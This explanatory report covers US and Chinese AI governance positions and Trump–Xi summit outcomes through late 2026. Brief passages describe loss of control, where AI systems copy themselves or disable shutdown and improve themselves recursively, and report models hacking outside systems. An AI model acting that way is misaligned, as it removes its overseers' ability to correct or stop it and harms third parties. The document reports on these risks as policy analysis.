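# The United States, China and AI governance: stated positions and what leaders' summits have produced

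## Background: who speaks for each government, and two meanings of "superintelligence"

AI governance is the set of rules, agreements and institutions governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The governments of the United States and China have the most influence on it because their countries' companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and in 2026 they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI (the bilateral dialogue) and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents (the incident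 channel).

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, though they make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. The US government uses export controls to decide which of these chips may go to China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers cannot easily do without. Sedensky reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) that in early November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was still pressing Beijing to keep its past promises on rare earths.

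Each government therefore controls something that the other's AI industry needs, and a deal between these two alone would cover most frontier AI development. Other countries may not welcome such a deal. After the May summit, Liu warned in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that American allies might see the two leaders as settling technology controls and supply chains without consulting them.

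### Who speaks for whom

On the American side, Trump's statements carry the most authority. Below him, the main spokesman on AI talks with China is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, because the AI talks developed within the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the September exchanges on AI within consultations on economic and trade issues, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent used those pre-summit meetings to work on the incident channel. In November, Bessent told an American audience that the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods and open a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

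Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, speaks for the administration on general technology policy. On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, he told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. Within the same week, Bessent was arranging a new institution between two countries. The positions are compatible because Kratsios was arguing against global institutions, but either official's statements alone would give a one-sided picture of American policy.

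Xi has the same role in China, and foreigners mostly learn what Xi said in a meeting from official summaries. He Lifeng, a vice premier, handles the economic talks and spoke with Greer on the November call. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, also sits on the Political Bureau, the small body at the top of the Communist Party, so a briefing by Wang carries the party's authority as well as the ministry's. Wang gave the official account of the September visit. Foreign ministry spokespeople answer reporters' questions day to day, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes the approved wording.

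The two sides agree that the relationship between their presidents is central to US–China relations. Bessent said in the November speech that it now defines them, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Wang Yi had already called the leaders' exchanges, by then three meetings and five phone calls in Trump's second term, the relationship's "most valuable strategic asset", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). AI policy between the two countries can therefore move quickly through leader-level talks, but much also depends on two people.

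Many prominent Americans who talk about AI and China, including company heads, state governors and members of Congress, do not speak for the government. Congress writes the statutes and the Senate must consent to treaties, but no single member can commit the country to anything.

### A post, a speech, a fact sheet, a signed text

Trump often announces positions on Truth Social, his own social network. On the day of the September summit, he posted about AI and added, "That is China's position also", as quoted in The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Such a post is good evidence of what Trump wants at the time, but not of China's position, because no Chinese official helped write it.

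A speech from a prepared text is firmer, though it still commits only the speaker's side. Bessent's staff wrote the November remarks in advance and the Treasury published them, so other officials can quote them and foreign diplomats can hold Bessent to them.

After a summit, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting; the White House often calls its version a fact sheet. Readouts are the main record of what the leaders did on AI, but they need careful reading because each government chooses what to include. Liu compared the two accounts of the May summit. Both governments used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but American officials described that relationship in terms of aircraft orders, farm purchases and a new Board of Trade, while Wang Yi described it in terms of respect for China's "core interests" and competition kept within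 proper limits. In the Chinese readout, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries; the White House did not mention Taiwan. The White House named rare earths as a concern, but China's main diplomatic readout did not.

By September the White House had added "respect" to the shared phrase from May, writing that the relationship would rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Explaining China's interpretation of the three words to reporters, Wang Yi said that "respect" covers each country's political system and core interests, and that "fairness" rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". If Chinese officials apply that interpretation of fairness to AI, it would be hard to reconcile with an American policy of staying ahead. The White House's wording neither accepts nor rejects it.

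A workable test of a summit outcome is whether both governments report the same thing. The incident channel meets it, since CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments announced it. The accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it respected the American choice of term and continued to use "AI".

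A text that both governments sign has one agreed wording, which avoids the problem of rival summaries, but the governments can still interpret it differently. Its legal force varies. A joint statement is a political promise. A treaty in the American sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. Only the American president signs an executive order, and it directs only American agencies.

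### Superintelligence and "SI"

In research and in the technology industry, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes it as still hypothetical. A system that writes excellent software or wins a mathematics prize does not qualify on that ground alone, because it would also have to far exceed the best humans at nearly everything else.

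The White House, by contrast, uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order defines SI using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. That definition covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, which includes spam filters and software that recommends films.

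In the order, Trump's reasons for the change concern "today's frontier systems" and their rapid progress, but the definition covers even simple systems such as spam filters. He has also given other reasons, including that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. On 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. That is closer to the researchers' worry than to the legal text, so he too may not keep the two senses apart.

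The order does not change the law, only vocabulary, so existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Kratsios had 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period expired at the end of November. A narrower definition would bring the two meanings closer together. On 6 December Giella was still giving the broad definition, and found federal agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has promised that Congress will keep "super intelligence" for frontier models at or near the high bar.

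Chinese officials have kept the terms apart. Chinese has separate words for artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*) and super intelligence (*chaoji zhineng*). When a reporter asked about the American usage, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson used only *rengong zhineng* in reply (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, "Foreign Ministry spokesperson answers a question on artificial intelligence", 2026). If a Chinese document later used *chaoji zhineng*, readers would have to work out whether Beijing had adopted Trump's name for AI or had begun to talk about machines more intelligent than people.

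Trump's post on the day of the September summit can be read in two very different ways, depending on what "Super Intelligence" means. He wrote that it would be a big topic with Xi, then added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." If he meant all AI, he was saying that AI needs no new rules and that companies should carry on. If he meant superintelligence as researchers use the word, leaving it where it is would amount to a ban on building it, because the technology does not exist yet. The context shows that he meant all AI, because he went on to say that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice, which already prosecutes people who break existing law.

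A headline saying that the leaders discussed superintelligence doesn't show which meaning they had in mind. They could have talked about chip sales or chatbot fraud, or about whether anyone should build a system that no one can switch off. Spelling helps only a little. Industry writes the term as one word and the White House as two capitalized words, but newspapers follow neither convention. The Straits Times described the bilateral dialogue as one on "superintelligence", while Newsroom America called it an AI dialogue.

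### Loss of control

People who want heads of government to discuss superintelligence do so because of the possibility of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen suddenly, if a system pursuing some goal copied itself to other computers or disabled the means of shutting it down. It could also happen slowly, as people handed over more and more decisions until they lacked the knowledge or the means to take them back. Many researchers worry most about AI that does AI research, because if each generation of systems designs a better one, their capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it.

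Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person does harm with an AI system that works as that person intends. In September, officials spoke mostly about misuse. Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" together, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), and Trump's guardrail relied on a prosecutor. But if a system escapes its developer's control, there may be no one to charge, or only a company that followed every rule in force. The damage could also spread to other countries, so even bitter rivals could have reason to warn each other.

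Both governments also speak of human control, the principle that people, not AI systems, must direct the technology or make certain decisions. They state this principle differently, and a government can endorse it without accepting that loss of control is likely.

### A ladder of outcomes

Summits could produce very different results on AI, which can be ranked by how much each government gives up. Most of these possible results have precedents in arms control.

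1. **Mention in a readout.** One or both governments record that the leaders talked about AI. Nobody has promised anything.
2. **Shared principle.** Both governments endorse the same proposition. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The sentence dismantled no missiles, though later negotiators could appeal to it.
3. **Standing dialogue.** Named officials meet on a schedule. Outsiders can check whether the meetings take place, and much less easily whether they achieve anything.
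4. **Warning channel.** Each government undertakes to tell the other when something goes wrong. The model is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. To work, a channel needs people at both ends and a common idea of what counts as an incident; in September Berkowitz found it unclear which AI incidents would qualify.
5. **Agreed limits.** Each side gives up something it could otherwise do, such as training models beyond a certain capability. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set a limit of this kind without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it.
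6. **Verified treaty.** The parties accept limits and also a means of checking them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed.

Governments can take the steps on this ladder out of order. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline 22 years before Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." An agreement's place on the ladder also doesn't determine its subject. A warning channel for "SI incidents" might cover a runaway frontier model, or only an ordinary software failure at a bank.

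Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles were. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it takes large data centres of specialized chips, so proposals for verifying limits on AI tend to start by counting the chips.

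## The American position, from the 2025 AI Action Plan to November 2026

Joe Biden, president until January 2025, wanted companies to check advanced AI for dangers before selling it to the public. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House to make sure their AI products were safe before release. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the promises called for outside scrutiny but left open who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government.

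### The Action Plan and the refusal at the United Nations

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 23 July 2025 his administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. The encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan* contrasts Biden's emphasis on safety, risk management and equity with the new plan's emphasis on deregulation, infrastructure and competition with China. The plan opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to that passage, which researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

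In the last part of the plan, on foreign policy, the administration said it wanted to export American AI to allies, enforce chip export controls more strictly and, in the words of one heading, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, quotes the plan's criticism that some of these bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. The plan still called for robust American participation in them, because China might otherwise take America's place. Steptoe adds that the administration generally prefers bilateral or American-led arrangements to multilateral ones. That preference helps explain how the same government could refuse global rules in 2025 and agree to a dialogue with Beijing in 2026.

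The plan also directed agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to build up the federal government's capacity to respond to AI incidents. In 2026, the idea of evaluating models returned in the testing of new models, and the idea of incident response returned, in a different form, in the incident channel with China.

Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, expressed the plan's distrust of international bodies at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. Many heads of state had come to New York asking for urgent cooperation on AI. Kratsios told them that the United States totally rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. His objection went beyond sovereignty. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he called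 existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, an "ideological fixation". A government that takes this view has little reason to want a treaty against loss of control of AI, regardless of who drafts it.

Supporters thought the speech was overdue. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised it as a respectful but firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy. Other officials soon repeated the message. That autumn, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", while offering to work with individual countries on innovation. Kratsios's appeal to the Security Council in September 2026 was milder than the previous year's speech, but Trump had used the harsher language in the same city a day earlier.

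### Mythos and the review of models before release

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. Such models can help both defend and attack networks. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary for Republican members of Congress, warns that these models can find unknown vulnerabilities on their own, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input.

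The government had been testing some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release since 2024, under agreements with both companies. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier approach of innovating fast, without guardrails, to beat China. Later that month the White House prepared an executive order on the subject and invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign it. It then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

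Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The most important change was to how long the government would have a new model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

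The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in steps. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose together which outside organizations should get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before similar tools spread.

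Each of these steps requires the developer's consent. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. No official gains the power to stop a release, whatever the tests find. The threshold for review is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its operators or gave expert advice on making a pathogen would not qualify on those grounds.

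In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding nevertheless called the order the administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far. The White House was reluctant to describe the order that way and said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and in the first week of August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government withheld the resulting rules from the public, which displeased smaller AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly what the companies agreed to do.

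By the end of the summer, the United States had a formal framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Earlier, it had relied on separate agreements with a few companies. It had considered a longer review but dropped the idea, and it had not made review compulsory.

### The president's words in autumn 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to pace itself and called for global limits. On 13 September Trump rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added, according to Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*. The next day he took a much harder line in a series of posts on Truth Social. He described himself as "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", as quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). The only guardrail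 AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Schwartz (2026), in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, also quotes him describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy.

On 22 September, two days before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) contrasted the speech with a recent appeal for binding safety measures by the leaders of more than 20 countries, which neither the United States nor China signed.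 Trump compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, but he also called the technology amazing and added, "we have to be careful".

A week later Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company agreed to have "robust internal controls", to work with an independent external auditor to check them, and to set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to computer systems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the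 companies already took some of these steps or had promised them.

Like the promises Biden obtained from companies in 2023, those in the accord are subject to outside scrutiny but carry no penalty if broken. The accord is more specific about auditing. It also states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which is hard to reconcile with the posts of 14 September. Yet earlier on the day he signed it, Trump had promised that the government would not support guardrails.

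On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) described Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as heading it with Clayton, while Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed Ferguson as a member, alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Bessent's membership connects the group to the talks with China.

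Trump gave the Force the job of keeping the United States in the lead and protecting Americans' interests. It is to consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump did not mention any power to test or delay models. At the signing of the accord, he had suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Force may be the result of that suggestion, though its announced tasks go beyond checking on the companies.

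Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* in early November whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, Trump said the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters took the interview as a sign of some openness to safeguards but found it unclear how far it went (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

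### Whether the policy changed

Trump's position on AI guardrails went back and forth between September and November. He said on 13 September that guardrails could be added, and on 14 September that he was the only one AI needed. By the day of the Washington summit, he was calling the Department of Justice the guardrail. On 29 September he promised not to support guardrails, but in the November interview he said he did not mind them. That returned him roughly to his position of eight weeks earlier, the day before the hoax posts, rather than to a new one. His comment on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times is stronger evidence of a change of tone, but he made no proposal with it.

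Domestic policy shifted between May and August, when the government extended its testing to more companies and set up a formal framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Trump's harshest statements came later and did not reverse this shift. Even the reference to the Department of Justice had a basis in the June order, which directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

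Since then Trump has added the accord and the Force. Neither imposes a legal duty on developers, and the June order expressly avoids doing so. The American position on global governance has hardly changed. Kratsios in 2025 and Trump in 2026 each said that the United States "totally" rejected it. The agreement with China on a dialogue and an incident channel is new, but Trump played it down within days. When asked about cooperating with Beijing, he answered, "Why would I want to do anything?", because, he said, the United States was leading.

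American policy changed in one area, because of what new models could do to computer networks. On binding rules for companies and on international control, only the tone has changed so far, and not consistently. Foreign diplomats will learn more about what Washington would accept from the June order than from the interview.

### The argument for the stance, and the objections to it

The administration's main argument is about competition with China. Trump says the AI race will have a winner and a loser, and that the winner will set the standards and have the stronger military. He told CBS that Chinese companies face no comparable restrictions, so American rules that slow domestic companies give China the advantage.

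The claim about China is wrong as stated. Chinese regulators have required security assessments and registration for public chatbots since 2023. Trump could still be right that Chinese rules interfere less with frontier research, because they mainly cover services offered to the public.

How much a safety rule would reduce the American lead over China depends on the rule. If the lead is some months, a 90-day review matters far more than a 30-day one, which may be why the industry fought over the number. Even during a long review, a company could use the model internally and train the next one. Competition with China is a strong argument against a general slowdown that only one country observes, but a weak one against light testing. The administration evidently agrees about testing, since it expanded it.

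A more basic objection is that the race itself is a source of the danger. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that race dynamics drive frontier developers to make unsafe decisions, while the American people bear the consequences. Pascal wanted legal liability and regulation. Trump's position includes the reply that China would keep racing if the United States stopped. But that is also an argument for an agreement with China that would bind both countries, and it is why Amodei asked for limits that apply globally.

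The disagreement depends on which outcome people fear most. Those who most fear a China with much stronger AI than everyone else see a large American lead as protection. If the greater danger is an AI system that nobody can control, a lead mostly affects which country builds that system first. The leading country might use its extra time to make its models safer, but only if it is willing to slow down.

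The second argument concerns innovation and money. Trump wrote that regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and said he did not understand why their own leaders asked for it. Spending on data centres has sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market, so a sharp fall in investment would hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the September accord as balancing regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should trust the companies' intentions so much, and pointed to recent cases of AI systems hacking outside organizations.

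Events at OpenAI in a single week supported both views. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, without a government order. The next day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Self-policing can work, but when it fails, the public may learn of it only afterwards, from a newspaper. The accord's external auditors could help inform the public sooner if they publish their findings.

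The administration argues that international bodies produce vague codes and heavy rules, and that China uses them to extend its influence. Critics answer that China gains more influence when the United States keeps its distance from these bodies. Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that Washington was offering other countries a contract with an American supplier, while Chinese companies offered open models that a government could run and oversee itself. A country worried about its independence may find the Chinese offer more attractive.

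The plan's answer was to promote leading open models from American companies. Kratsios also promised to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. A country could then shape its own services, but it would still depend on the United States for the underlying equipment. Neither offer gives other governments a say in how American companies handle the most dangerous models, which many of those governments had come to the UN to ask for.

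Finally, Trump claims that fears of catastrophe are baseless. His evidence is that people who once predicted disaster from global warming "in 12 years" now predict it from AI. This is weak, because he offers nothing to show that they are the same people, and a failed climate forecast would be little evidence about AI. The people closest to the technology share some of the fear. Basu reported that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase doesn't show that disaster is likely, but it does make it hard to treat the worry as a hoax invented by the industry's enemies.

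### Advisers, Congress and the midterms

Administration officials take different positions on these questions. Security officials have obtained a process for testing models, in which the NSA decides which models are covered, but the White House says the process isn't oversight. When Trump signed the accord, his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who also signed it, called it only "a start".

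Other advisers warned Trump before the midterm elections that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans, according to Walker. Much of the anger was about local AI data centres. In a Gallup poll in March, nearly half of those surveyed strongly opposed building them in their area, and the opposition came from supporters of both parties.

Before the elections, Republicans controlled Congress and mostly left AI policy to the president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, attended the September meeting with the executives. Some states had passed their own AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to override such laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats that order as the background to the June order. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order alone, so a lasting national rule would have to come from Congress.

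Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will then be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, including for the rules that the White House and the companies agreed on in August and kept private. Passing a law will be harder because Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In practice, Democrats will need either his signature or many Republican votes.

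Trump's *60 Minutes* interview, which appeared within a week of the election, could matter here because he said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. The easiest bill for him to accept might be one that makes the September accord compulsory, since he has already endorsed the idea that its steps could become law. A bill requiring government approval before release would face much more resistance, because his June order disclaims such a requirement.

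The elections have less effect on dealings with China, because the president conducts the talks and Congress takes no part in them. But a law requiring audits or incident reporting would give American negotiators a firm policy to describe to Beijing, and it would stay in force even if the White House changed its mind.

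## The Chinese position, from the 2023 governance initiative to November 2026

While Trump's officials have rejected global rules for AI, the Chinese government has called for them since October 2023. That month Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), written five days after the forum closed.

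The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short document from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers both AI safety and access to the technology. On safety, Beijing asked governments to test AI systems and manage them according to their risk. It said developers should make their models easier to explain and trace, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also said that major countries should be prudent about military AI, and that no one should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's politics.

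The initiative's demands about access are just as prominent. Beijing said that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that the public should be able to get the technology on open-source terms. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text does not mention the United States, but a year earlier Washington had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Beijing also supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It did not propose inspections or a limit on how capable a model may be.

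### The 2025 plan and the organization in Shanghai

In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about growth: data centres and clean power, shared datasets, open-source communities, AI in factories and hospitals, and help for poorer countries. Only the tenth point is mainly about safety. It calls for timely risk assessments, a testing system, ways to trace AI services, and shared information about threats and emergencies. The plan mentions "controllability" but omits the 2023 initiative's sentence about keeping AI under human control, so Chinese concern about losing control has not grown steadily from one text to the next.

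The plan describes the UN as "the main channel" for governance and supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN global dialogue. It also suggests that leading countries set up platforms for recognizing one another's safety assessments. This may be the plan's closest proposal to what Washington now wants, since Bessent said in November 2026 that the two governments would share testing methods.

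At the same conference Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably to be based in Shanghai, according to Fudan University. Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative in September 2025, before other countries had signed up to WAICO. Unlike the similarly named 2023 initiative on AI, it covers the whole international system. Its principles are the sovereign equality of states, respect for international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical results. It has no separate AI programme, but Chinese diplomats can present their AI proposals as an application of it.

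Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia among them. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. The United States did not sign. Xi announced on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being", though an organization founded by treaty usually starts work only after enough signatories have ratified the treaty. The ministry's published aims are international cooperation and the healthy development of AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction", but they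 include no safety rule for members to follow.

WAICO is hard to reconcile with China's support for the UN. In 2023 Beijing supported talks within the UN on a new institution, and in 2026 it founded one that, as Caixin Global points out, operates outside the UN system. Beijing answers that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported Beijing's case by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which would also be an objection to a deal between Washington and Beijing.

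Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 conference, Schaefer wrote that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organizations had not been very successful. Schaefer thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than most because many countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they had no part in building. Schaefer still wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO was working.

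### Xi's speech and the third safety framework

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech at the Shanghai conference for the first time. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He offered developing countries practical help, including 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

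Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January, at a closed study session of the party leadership, Xi had raised the same danger about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi made safety the second of his four main points, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly.

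The most detailed official Chinese text on loss of control, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared two months later. It is the third edition of a guide first published in 2024. TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The committee drew on research institutes and companies for the new edition, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

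The second edition, in 2025, had already recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In the third, the committee describes AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems speed up their own progress by helping to improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is "preventing loss of control", and the committee wants research towards agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

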